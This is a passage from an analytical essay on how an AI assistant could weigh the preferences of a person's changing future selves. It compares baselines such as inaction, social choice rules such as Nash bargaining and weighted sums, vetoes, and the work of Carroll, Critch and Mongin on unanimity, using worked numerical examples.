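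Differences of this size matter for learned rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a self that gives its usual answer 94% of the time has a reward difference of about 2.75, while one that gives it 80% of the time has a difference of about 1.39. If two selves differed this much on the same question, the first would seem to care roughly twice as much as the second, even if it had only paid more attention.

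Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, so not all the instability was noise. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what they really thought. A designer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and respect those that came from reflection. Keswani and colleagues conclude that you can't reliably tell which kind of change a given person went through from records of their choices, even over several sessions.

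The researchers showed each repeated comparison twice in every session, which suggests a way to tell noise from real change. A change within a session is more likely to be noise, because the person has had little time to change their mind. An answer that is steady within each session but differs between sessions looks more like a real change. Keswani and colleagues also recommend asking people for their reasons. If Diana says she was too tired to read the options properly, the designer can discount her answer, but if she says that exercise no longer matters to her, she may have become a different self.

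Repeated questions can show that a self has changed, but not how much its preferences matter compared with those of the self it replaced. The designer still needs a shared yardstick to compare the two. Finding out which yardsticks remain stable through changes as large as Simone's or Aneri's would also take much longer studies, since Keswani and colleagues followed people for days rather than years.

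## Is inaction the right zero point, and whose gains count?

A designer who knew how to compare the selves' utilities would still have to choose a baseline for measuring each self's gains and decide which selves to include. Garrido-Merchán writes that designers must specify a fallback for each party to a bargain but usually leave it implicit. Carroll and colleagues make both choices explicitly, measuring gains relative to inaction and including every self the person could become.

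The running example shows how much depends on the fallback's value. If inaction is worth 3 more to self 2 than the designer thought, self 2's gain from every policy falls by 3, and policy A leaves self 2 worse off than inaction would. If inaction is worth 3 less, self 2's gains all rise by 3. Each cell of the table gives the gains of self 1 and self 2, with their product in brackets.

| Policy | Original figures | Inaction worth 3 more to self 2 | Inaction worth 3 less to self 2 |
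|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 and 2 (24) | 12 and −1 (ruled out) | 12 and 5 (**60**) |
| B | 8 and 4 (**32**) | 8 and 1 (8) | 8 and 7 (56) |
| C | 5 and 5 (25) | 5 and 2 (**10**) | 5 and 8 (40) |

If inaction is worth more to self 2, the Nash rule chooses C instead of B, and if it is worth less, the rule chooses A. The rule that maximises the sum of gains is less sensitive to the value of inaction, because changing that value changes every policy's sum by the same amount. It switches from A to B when inaction is worth 3 more to self 2, but only because A is then no longer allowed.

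### Doing nothing when the system is already in use

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the inaction policy represents a world without the assistant. Before anyone has used the assistant, its doing nothing is much the same as its not existing, but later the two can differ. Suppose someone used to manage their own medication and would have scored each day at 10. After a year of reminders they have lost the habit, so a day without a reminder would now score 2. A careless new version of the assistant that scores 4 is better than inaction, but much worse than never having had the assistant.

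A designer who compares each update with silence could approve a series of changes that leaves one of the person's selves much worse off than it was at the start. The more the person depends on the assistant, the worse off they would be if it were silent, so more policies pass that comparison. Comparing each update with the assistant's current behaviour would prevent further losses, but any harm the assistant had already done would become part of the baseline.

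Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify some kinds of content have a similar problem, because they need a neutral baseline. Carroll and colleagues report that the most common choice is a feed that shows the newest posts first. Other studies have used random recommendations, a different recommender system, or no platform.

Each of these baselines has its own bias. A chronological feed favours people who post often. The effect of random recommendations depends on the pool they come from. A different recommender may influence its users just as much, so doing better than it proves little. Having no platform comes closest to the system not existing, but researchers have to estimate what people would do with their time instead.

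Another problem with using "no platform" as the baseline is that every policy might fail Carroll and colleagues' two conditions. An assistant can always meet them by doing nothing, but a running platform has to show its users something, and every feed it could show might leave some self worse off than having no platform. That might be a good reason to close the platform. Carroll and colleagues advise particular caution about influence in settings where inaction is hard to define.

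Designers who can choose the baseline freely can use it to determine the result. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, raise a similar objection to a theory of collective choice in which the planner supplies a set of relevant outcomes. The planner could justify nearly any decision by picking a set that favours it. A designer could reduce this risk by fixing the baseline before finding out which policies it favours.

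### Other zero points

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest alternatives to inaction as the zero point for bargaining between moral theories. At the *random-dictator point*, each party gets its expected utility from a lottery that picks one party to decide everything. At the *anti-utopia point*, each party gets its lowest utility across all options, or across only the efficient ones. The table applies these ideas to two selves, assuming that each has an equal chance in the lottery and that the assistant can randomise.

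| Zero point | Gains over inaction at that point | Nash choice among A, B and C | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 and 0 | B | No conspiracy theories |
| Random dictator | 8.5 and 3.5 | A with probability 3/16, otherwise B | Conspiracy theories on half the steps, on average |
| Worst efficient outcome for each self | 5 and 2 | A with probability 1/8, otherwise B | Conspiracy theories on half the steps, on average |

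The zero point makes little difference in the running example, because the assistant mostly chooses B in every row, but it matters a great deal for Bob. A coin toss between the two Bobs (the random-dictator point) gives ordinary Bob an expected total of −135 over three steps, compared with 30 if the system leaves him alone. Any policy that is better than the coin toss for one Bob is worse for the other, so they are left with half the exposures. Starting from the coin toss gives both Bobs an equal claim to control the system, while starting from inaction gives ordinary Bob a claim to be left alone.

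The random-dictator point can be used without defining what doing nothing means. But as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, it is not well defined when a party has several favourites and the other parties care which one it picks. Stuck Taylor, for example, is equally happy with either career. Suppose, as before, that the cook and teacher selves each gain 1 from their own career and 0.5 from the other. If each of the three selves has an equal chance of deciding, the cook self's fallback is 5/6 if stuck Taylor would pick cooking and 2/3 if stuck Taylor would pick teaching.

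The anti-utopia point has a different weakness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate it with Abdullah, who awards charitable grants and divides his credence between a theory on which all sentient animals count and one on which only humans do. The table shows the value of four proposals under each theory.

| Proposal | All-animals theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
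| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, so listing them shouldn't affect the choice. Without them, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and with equal credences the Nash rule selects the disease project, with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. Adding them changes the worst outcomes to −50 and 0, and the rule then selects cash, with a product of 600 against 585 for the disease project. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding such shifts by considering only efficient options. Using inaction as the zero point also avoids them, because adding a terrible policy doesn't change what happens when the assistant does nothing.

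Another possible fallback gives each self control over a share of the assistant's resources. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft with the available bricks saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Someone divides their credence equally between a theory that favours saving the canaries and one that favours saving the giraffes. If half the bricks go to each shaft, debris washes into both and every animal dies. If nobody does anything, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive, so inaction is a much better starting point by the standards of both theories.

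### Does inaction favour the status quo?

Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach may privilege inaction. How serious this is depends on what would happen without the assistant. Suppose a friend sends Bob conspiracy theories every day, and Bob will come to believe them unless the assistant filters them out. Each filtered step raises ordinary Bob's total by 110 but lowers believing Bob's by 200, so believing Bob can veto the filter under the same condition that stopped the assistant from converting Bob.

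A defender can reply that the condition is meant to limit what an assistant may impose on people, not to identify the best life for them. If the friend converts Bob, the friend is to blame. We often accept this distinction in dealings between people, for instance when we let someone make a mistake that we could prevent only by interfering. The reply is convincing when the assistant would be acting uninvited, but less so if Bob installed the filter himself or if the conspiracy theories come from the platform that runs the assistant.

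A veto also guarantees people only what the status quo gives them. *The Cherry-Picking Trap (2026)* describes a model that the political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978. A legislature proposes a policy, represented by a number, and an executive accepts or vetoes it. A veto leaves the status quo, 0, in force. Each side wants the policy as close as possible to its own ideal. If the executive's ideal is 2, it will accept anything from 0 to 4, so a legislature that wants 10 can propose 4 and leave the executive no better off than before. If the status quo were 1, the executive would reject anything above 3.

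Likewise, a self that would be miserable under inaction gets little from its veto, because almost any help is an improvement. The Nash rule doesn't correct this. When inaction was worth 3 less to self 2, the rule chose A, the policy self 2 likes least of the three. Someone who thinks the worst-off self should have priority will therefore object to letting its poor outcome under inaction weaken its claim.

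### Who gets a veto

A policy must not make any self worse off, so adding a self can remove policies from the unambiguously desirable set but never add any. Suppose the person could become a fanatic who opposes all help from machines and would lose 0.001 under each of policies A, B and C. Only inaction would then meet the condition, however much the other selves would gain from A, B or C.

Because every reachable self has a veto, an assistant that is merely able to turn someone into a fanatic needs the fanatic's approval, even if the fanatic never exists. If an upgrade made the assistant more persuasive, the assistant could produce more selves and might have to stop giving help that it gave before, even if it never used its new powers.

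One remedy is to give vetoes only to selves that could arise if the assistant did nothing. That would exclude a fanatic whom only the assistant could create, but also the reluctant poet's later self, who dislikes his life only after the assistant has pushed him into poetry. The ambitious earlier self wants the push, so no self with a veto would object. Carroll and colleagues found that the assistant does push the man into poetry when its objective is based only on the selves that arise without it. Another remedy is to exclude any self that manipulation would create, but the designer would then need the theory of legitimate influence that ParetoUD was meant to make unnecessary.

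Adding selves usually makes Pareto efficiency easier to satisfy because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, one policy must then be at least as good as another for one more self in order to dominate it. But if the existing selves are indifferent between two policies, adding a self can make one of them inefficient. If stuck Taylor were the only self, both careers would be efficient. Adding cook Taylor would make teaching inefficient, because cooking would be better for cook Taylor and no worse for stuck Taylor. Adding teacher Taylor as well would make teaching efficient again.

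### Copies and continuous ranges of selves

Adding an exact copy of a self changes neither condition, because the copy approves and rejects the same policies as the original. It doesn't change the smallest gain either. But counting self 2 three times changes the Nash rule's choice from B to C, and it also ties B and C at 20 each in an equally weighted sum.

Weights can solve this problem if dividing a self also divides its weight, but selves have no credences that could serve as weights. Weighting selves by how long the person spends as each one gives the assistant a reason to produce selves that are easily satisfied. Weighting them by how long each would last if the assistant did nothing removes that reason, but it gives energised Diana no weight, because Diana stays tired without nudges.

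When the selves form a continuous range, the designer must choose weights before adding or multiplying their gains. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the video game Overcooked in which an AI system cooks with a person whose tastes change. A number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 measures how much the person likes handling onions. Besides the game's own points, the person gets $\theta$ for each onion they put in a pot and $1-\theta$ for each plate they deliver. Each onion moves $\theta$ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0. The AI system can therefore change the person's tastes by blocking their way to the plates.

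Checking unambiguous desirability is still easy if we include every $\theta$ from 0 to 1. If a policy leads to $S$ more points, $N$ more onions and $P$ more plates than inaction, on average, the gain of self $\theta$ is

$$G_\theta(\pi) = S + \theta N + (1-\theta)P.$$

This is a straight line in $\theta$, so if the selves at 0 and 1 don't lose, no self between them does. Adding up the gains, however, requires a weighting $w(\theta)$, and the sum becomes the integral

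$$\int_0^1 w(\theta)\, G_\theta(\pi)\, d\theta.$$

The Nash rule needs the same weighting, and maximises the integral of $w(\theta)\log G_\theta(\pi)$.

If the designer gives every value of $\theta$ equal weight, the choice of policy can depend on how the selves are numbered, which is arbitrary. Suppose one policy gives the person 6 more onions than inaction, another gives them 8 more plates, and neither changes the score. The gains are $6\theta$ and $8(1-\theta)$. With equal weight on every $\theta$, the average gains are 3 and 4, so the policy that gives plates ranks higher. We could equally well label each self by $\theta^2$ without changing the selves or their preferences. Equal weight on those labels raises the average $\theta$ from 1/2 to 2/3, so the average gains become 4 and about 2.7, and the policy that gives onions ranks higher.

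### The same numbers, opposite judgements

Carroll and colleagues argue that we can't tell from the mathematics which selves have a legitimate claim, because Bob's and Diana's cases have identical rewards and transitions, yet many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. If we could, the weights would be easier to choose.

Every rule discussed so far treats the two cases alike. Unambiguous desirability means leaving both Bob and Diana alone, while an equally weighted sum means converting Bob and nudging Diana. A shared benchmark, such as avoiding a toothache, might show that a unit of reward is worth more to energised Diana than to believing Bob, but that information would come from outside the model.

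One natural objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Bob's new beliefs may rest on falsehoods, while Diana may have bought the trainer for days when she is tired. If the model included these facts, the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. A social media system, for example, may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and each kind of influence raises its own questions about legitimacy. People who know all the facts may also still disagree about Diana. Someone who values her autonomy might say she is entitled to be left alone when she is tired.

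The designer could account for Diana's purchase by changing the baseline. Suppose she signed up for constant nudges while energised, and the designer therefore treats nudging as the default. Each missed nudge now leaves energised Diana 200 worse off and tired Diana 110 better off. Because every omission makes energised Diana worse off, constant nudging becomes the only unambiguously desirable policy. Bob signed no such agreement, so his baseline remains inaction. ParetoUD can then give different results for the two cases, but only because the designer has decided that energised Diana's agreement binds her tired self.

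### Selves who may never exist

Counting a fixed set of selves, whether or not they ever exist, removes the assistant's incentive to create satisfied ones, but it doesn't always protect ordinary Bob. An assistant that maximized an equally weighted sum of the selves' utilities would still convert him, because believing Bob wants the conspiracy theories more than ordinary Bob wants to avoid them.

The designer also has to keep the set of reachable selves fixed after deployment. If conspiracy theories changed Bob permanently, a designer who listed the reachable selves again would find only the believer, who is content. A similar problem could arise if the designer learns each self's rewards from other people in the same state of mind. If a popular system had already converted most people like Bob, there might be few unconverted people left to learn from.

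People might most trust the judgement of selves that no policy could produce. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows everything relevant and judges impartially. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI systems should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A designer could add such an ideal self to the set, and its veto could help where all the reachable selves agree on something that seems bad for the person. For instance, Pettigrew's unhappy parent prefers adoption both before and after, but an ideal self might object to exchanging a life valued at 120 for one valued at 12.

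But an ideal Diana couldn't authorise the trainer to nudge her, because tired Diana would still have a veto. To allow the nudge, the designer would have to let the ideal self overrule the others, which means choosing one reward function as the right one. Nobody can ask an ideal self what it wants, so the designer would also have to work out its preferences, and might mistake their own values for Diana's.

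## Does declining to choose a rule avoid the comparison?

A designer who has settled on a baseline and a set of selves might still decline to choose a social choice rule. Carroll and colleagues' proposed objective allows this, because it accepts any policy that meets their two conditions, and neither condition needs a common scale. But the assistant has to follow one policy. If it follows A, self 2 gains 2 when it could have gained 4 or 5 under another policy.

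### The weights behind an efficient choice

When lotteries are available, every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the selves' gains. To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with self 1's gain on the horizontal axis and self 2's on the vertical axis. A is at (12, 2), B at (8, 4), C at (5, 5) and inaction at (0, 0), and lotteries fill in the shape between these corners.

If one unit for self 2 counts as much as $k$ units for self 1, points with the same weighted sum, $G_1 + kG_2$, lie on a straight line with slope $-1/k$, and lines further out have larger sums. If we slide a line outwards until it is about to leave the shape, the last point it touches has the largest sum. Self 2 loses one unit for every two that self 1 gains in moving from B to A, and one for every three in moving from C to B. This is why, when we rescaled self 2's gains earlier, the point with the largest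 sum changed from A to B at $k = 2$ and from B to C at $k = 3$.

| Choice | Values of $k$ that fit it |
|---|---|
| A | At most 2 |
| A with probability 2/11, otherwise B | Exactly 2 |
| B | From 2 to 3 |
| C | At least 3 |

The second row is the lottery that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects. It fits only one value of $k$ because the line has to lie along the whole edge between A and B.

Critch (2017) proves a general version for two parties in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*: a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum with no negative weights. One of the weights may be zero, because Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is strictly better for both parties. Under the stricter definition used here, and with finitely many policies to mix, a Pareto-optimal policy always maximises a weighted sum with only positive weights. Diffractor points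 out in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that we can also start from the outcome and calculate the weight each party received.

The result depends on lotteries. Suppose an assistant can't randomise and has three policies, with gains to two selves of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The middle policy is efficient, but it doesn't maximise the weighted sum of gains under any weights. With equal weights, its sum is 8 and each of the others has 10, and unequal weights make one of the others better still. If the assistant can toss a coin to choose between the other two policies, each self has an expected gain of 5, so the middle policy is no longer efficient.

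### What the weights commit the designer to

A designer can reply that acting as if one had weights is not the same as comparing the selves' welfare. Someone who picks A because it comes first in the alphabet has no opinion about whose gains matter more. The choice is consistent both with counting a unit equally for the two selves and with hardly counting self 2 at all. The weights also depend on the scale of the recorded rewards. If self 2's rewards were ten times as large, A would fit weights on self 2 of up to 0.2 instead of 2.

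This reply is right about what the designer has asserted, but it doesn't make the choice neutral between the selves, because self 2 gets the same small gain whatever the designer believes.

Arbitrary choices can also follow a pattern that nobody intended. Suppose the designer's software tests policies in the present self's order of preference and stops at the first one that meets both conditions. Whenever several policies meet them, the software picks the one the present self likes best. An observer could infer from these choices that the present self is given a heavy weight, even though nobody decided on that weight or had to defend it.

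Declining to choose a rule is also difficult in practice. The simplest way to find an efficient policy is to give each self's reward function a positive weight and maximise the weighted sum, because this combines several reward functions into one. The designer can add a constraint that no self does worse than under inaction. Carroll and colleagues expect their objective to be hard to optimise, so designers may well use this shortcut, and they would then have to choose the weights.

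### Two ways to waste gains

Tossing a coin between A and C to avoid choosing weights may seem fair, but it is wasteful. It gives selves 1 and 2 expected gains of 8.5 and 3.5. Choosing A with probability 1/8 and B with probability 7/8 would give them 8.5 and 3.75, which is better for self 2 and no worse for self 1. Giving A, B and C a one in three chance each has the same flaw. The selves would expect about 8.33 and 3.67, while choosing A with probability 1/12 and B otherwise would give them about 8.33 and 3.83.

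A lottery between efficient policies is efficient only if a single set of weights fits all of them. The coin toss is inefficient because only weights of at most 2 fit A and only weights of at least 3 fit C.

A similar loss can occur without randomness when the assistant makes several decisions. Suppose it first chooses between gains of (1, 2) and (10, 1), and then between (2, 1) and (1, 10). In each decision, neither option dominates the other, so an assistant that requires only efficiency may choose either. The table shows the total gains from each combination.

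| | Then (2, 1) | Then (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| First (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, 12) |
| First (10, 1) | (12, 2) | **(11, 11)** |

An assistant that chooses (1, 2) and then (2, 1) leaves each self with a total of 3 when each could have had 11. The first choice maximises a weighted sum only if self 2's weight is at least 9 times self 1's, and the second only if it is at most 1/9 of self 1's. Using the same positive weights for both decisions would have prevented the loss, because choices that each maximise the same weighted sum also maximise that weighted sum of the totals.

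Requiring efficiency over whole policies prevents both losses without the designer having to state any weights. The requirement rules out a plan with totals of (3, 3) when another has totals of (11, 11). It also rules out a plan that begins by tossing a coin between A and C when another begins with a better lottery.

But the condition protects the selves only if it applies to everything that affects their prospects. If the designer tosses the coin before training and then installs A or C, the policy is efficient, but the selves' prospects before the toss were still 8.5 and 3.5. Likewise, two systems may together produce the (3, 3) result even if each follows an efficient policy for its own task.

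An assistant that plans everything together also has to keep to its plan. Suppose it starts on the efficient plan of (1, 2) followed by (1, 10), then reconsiders after the first step. Both remaining options are efficient when compared only with each other, so it might now pick (2, 1), and the selves would again end up with (3, 3). To avoid this, it must remember either its plan or the weights the plan fits.

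Economists have looked for ways to link many decisions so that people can gain by trading one off against another. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) discusses a method by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein that requires each person's reports over many decisions to match a known distribution of preferences. Someone who claims to care intensely about one decision must then claim to care less about others. As the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach efficiency and people have little reason to lie. But the method assumes that preferences on one decision are independent of those on the others. This assumption fails when each decision changes what people want next.

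### Efficiency at each step or over the whole plan

Parkes and Procaccia's own model is about such changes. Their main example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group with millions of members that repeatedly chooses a cause to campaign for. Each campaign changes the members' opinions and so affects which cause they favour next. The organisation's staff have a goal of their own, such as building consensus, and look for the policy that best achieves it over time.

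Parkes and Procaccia require Pareto optimality at every step, so if all the members currently prefer one cause to another, the organisation must not choose the second. In a longer version of the paper, they say that the condition's value is self-evident and that members would be outraged by a violation. The condition also stops staff from building consensus by starting with a cause that nobody likes.

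Kulkarni and Neth disagree. They imagine a case where everyone now prefers $x$ to $y$, but $y$ will probably lead to a much better future. They argue that a planner who cares about long-run welfare should often choose $y$ in such cases. They accept that the stepwise condition might suit a series of votes, but they don't think it suits the pursuit of long-run welfare.

Some of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the selves are ranking. Suppose every self scores a film at 2 and a dull exercise session at 1, but the exercise leads to a later benefit that every self scores at 5, while nothing of value follows the film. The selves all prefer the film if they rank only the present step, but they all prefer the exercise, by 6 to 2, if they rank the whole courses of events. The stepwise condition forbids this unanimous choice of exercise only because the condition ignores later benefits.

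Kulkarni and Neth's argument is less convincing when the future is better because people have become easier to please. They score each step by the preferences people have at that step. Influence therefore scores best by their criterion in Carroll and colleagues' example of the added constant, unless the planner discounts the future heavily, even though both selves want the assistant to do nothing. The table compares the criteria on this case, the exercise session and the two decisions above.

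| Course of action | Efficiency at each step | Kulkarni and Neth's sum | Efficiency over whole policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull exercise with a later benefit for every self | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Influence that both selves oppose | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| Choosing (1, 2) and then (2, 1) | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |

Efficiency over whole policies, which is the version that Carroll and colleagues use, gives the most plausible answer in all three cases.

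The stepwise condition is easier to apply because a designer can enforce it by ruling out the forbidden options in each situation separately. Parkes and Procaccia show that, when the numbers of options and member types are fixed, a computer can find the best policy under such a condition in time polynomial in the number of members. A designer cannot check whether a policy as a whole is efficient by looking at one situation at a time, as the two decisions show.

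### When the parties disagree about the facts

So far, all the selves have judged policies using the same probabilities. Critch considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a household robot, who have different goals and different beliefs about the world. They disagree even though each knows what the other believes.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

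Critch proves that a robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. An efficient robot has to adjust the weights as it goes along. If party $i$ starts with weight $w_i$, its weight after the robot has made the observations $o$ is proportional to

$$w_i \times P_i(o),$$

where $P_i(o)$ is the probability that party $i$ gave to those observations, given what the robot had done. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. A second observation on which they disagreed just as strongly, and Alice was right again, would make it 81 times Bob's.

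The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising confidence in rival hypotheses as evidence arrives. Here the evidence changes how much weight the robot gives to each party's wishes. Critch finds this a little counterintuitive but shows that efficiency requires it, because any policy without these shifts would leave a bet that Alice and Bob both wanted to make.

When the parties share the same beliefs, their predictions are equally good, so the weights never change and the result is a fixed weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Carroll and colleagues' model is an example of this case.

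A designer could instead let each self judge policies by its own beliefs. Suppose cook Taylor is sure that a trial month in a kitchen would go well, and teacher Taylor is sure that it would go badly. Both might welcome a plan to try the kitchen, then continue if the month goes well and switch to teaching if it goes badly. But a good month would show only that cook Taylor was right about the kitchen, not that cook Taylor's wishes deserve more weight. The two selves also can't agree to a bet and be held to it, as Alice and Bob can, because neither self exists yet.

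### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both want their bet, but no single estimate of the odds could justify it to both of them. If the true probability of red is $p$, Alice's expected payoff is $30p$ and Bob's is $30(1-p)$. These add up to 30, while splitting the cake gives a total of 40, so at least one of them would do better with the split whatever $p$ is.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that agreement of this kind has no authority. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group expects and hopes that the bridge will sweep away the old way of life. The other expects only a little extra convenience and wants the old way of life to survive. Their opposed beliefs and opposed values cancel out, so both groups support the bridge. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. The obituary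 *Philippe Mongin* gives a more alarming case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

Mongin argues that a preference by itself gives an outside observer no reason to act. The reasons behind it might, but in these cases the parties' reasons conflict. To decide between them, the observer would need a principle of arbitration, and the Pareto principle doesn't contain one. Mongin concludes only that the parties' agreement doesn't settle whether to build the bridge, not that building it would be wrong.

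Critch and Mongin therefore treat the same kind of case differently. Critch keeps unanimity and lets the weights follow the predictions, while Mongin restricts unanimity. In support, Mongin cites his own theorem that if the parties differ in both beliefs and values, an observer with one consistent set of each can't respect all their unanimous preferences without, at best, adopting one party's beliefs or values outright. Critch's robot avoids this because it doesn't separate beliefs from values. It acts as if either Alice's beliefs were true and her wishes were the right ones to serve, or Bob's beliefs were true and his wishes were the right ones.

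Even a shared judgement about the facts can mislead. Mongin describes an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own and put it back. Each is asked whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, since the other person probably drew black. If both say odd, an observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two and both answers are wrong.

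One response is to respect unanimity only when the parties share the same probabilities, as Carroll and colleagues' selves do. Mongin thinks this doesn't go far enough. In a second version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Some people want the first result and regret the second, while others feel the opposite. Both groups support the bridge because each cares more about the result it wants. Mongin considers this unanimity spurious too.

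This extension is harder to accept. Nobody in the second version is mistaken about what they will get, and the parties to a bargain usually have different reasons for agreeing to it. If opposed reasons were enough to discredit an agreement, they would discredit most compromises between selves.

Unanimity among the selves could be meant to show what the assistant may do or what is good for the person. The philosopher John Broome, in a 1991 passage on the quotations page *Pareto principle*, calls the principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects what individuals prefer with what is good overall. He thinks we should connect preferences with what ought to happen, as democracy does, or individual good with the general good. Carroll and colleagues' defence of unanimous selves is closer to the democratic idea, since it appeals to the person's autonomy. On that reading, the selves' agreement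 can permit the assistant to act without showing that the person will be better off. For instance, it would permit the nudge for Pettigrew's unhappy parent but not prove that the nudge was good for them.

Using the same probabilities for every self doesn't fully remove spurious unanimity either, because a self's beliefs can also affect its rewards. Suppose the assistant could sign Bob up for a fact-checking service. Ordinary Bob is 95% sure that it would debunk the conspiracy theories, and believing Bob is 95% sure that it would confirm them. Each values the result he expects at 10 and the opposite result at −10, so signing up has an expected value of 9 for each. If the model treats signing up as a single outcome, both Bobs gain 9 and the policy is unambiguously desirable.

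If the model instead treats debunking and confirmation as separate outcomes, it must use the same probability for both Bobs. With a 95% chance of debunking, ordinary Bob still gains 9, but believing Bob loses 9 and can veto the policy. The more detailed model removes the spurious agreement, but it also removes a service that many people would want Bob to have. The designer has to decide which of a self's beliefs to replace with better evidence and which to leave inside its rewards, and Pareto efficiency does not determine that choice.
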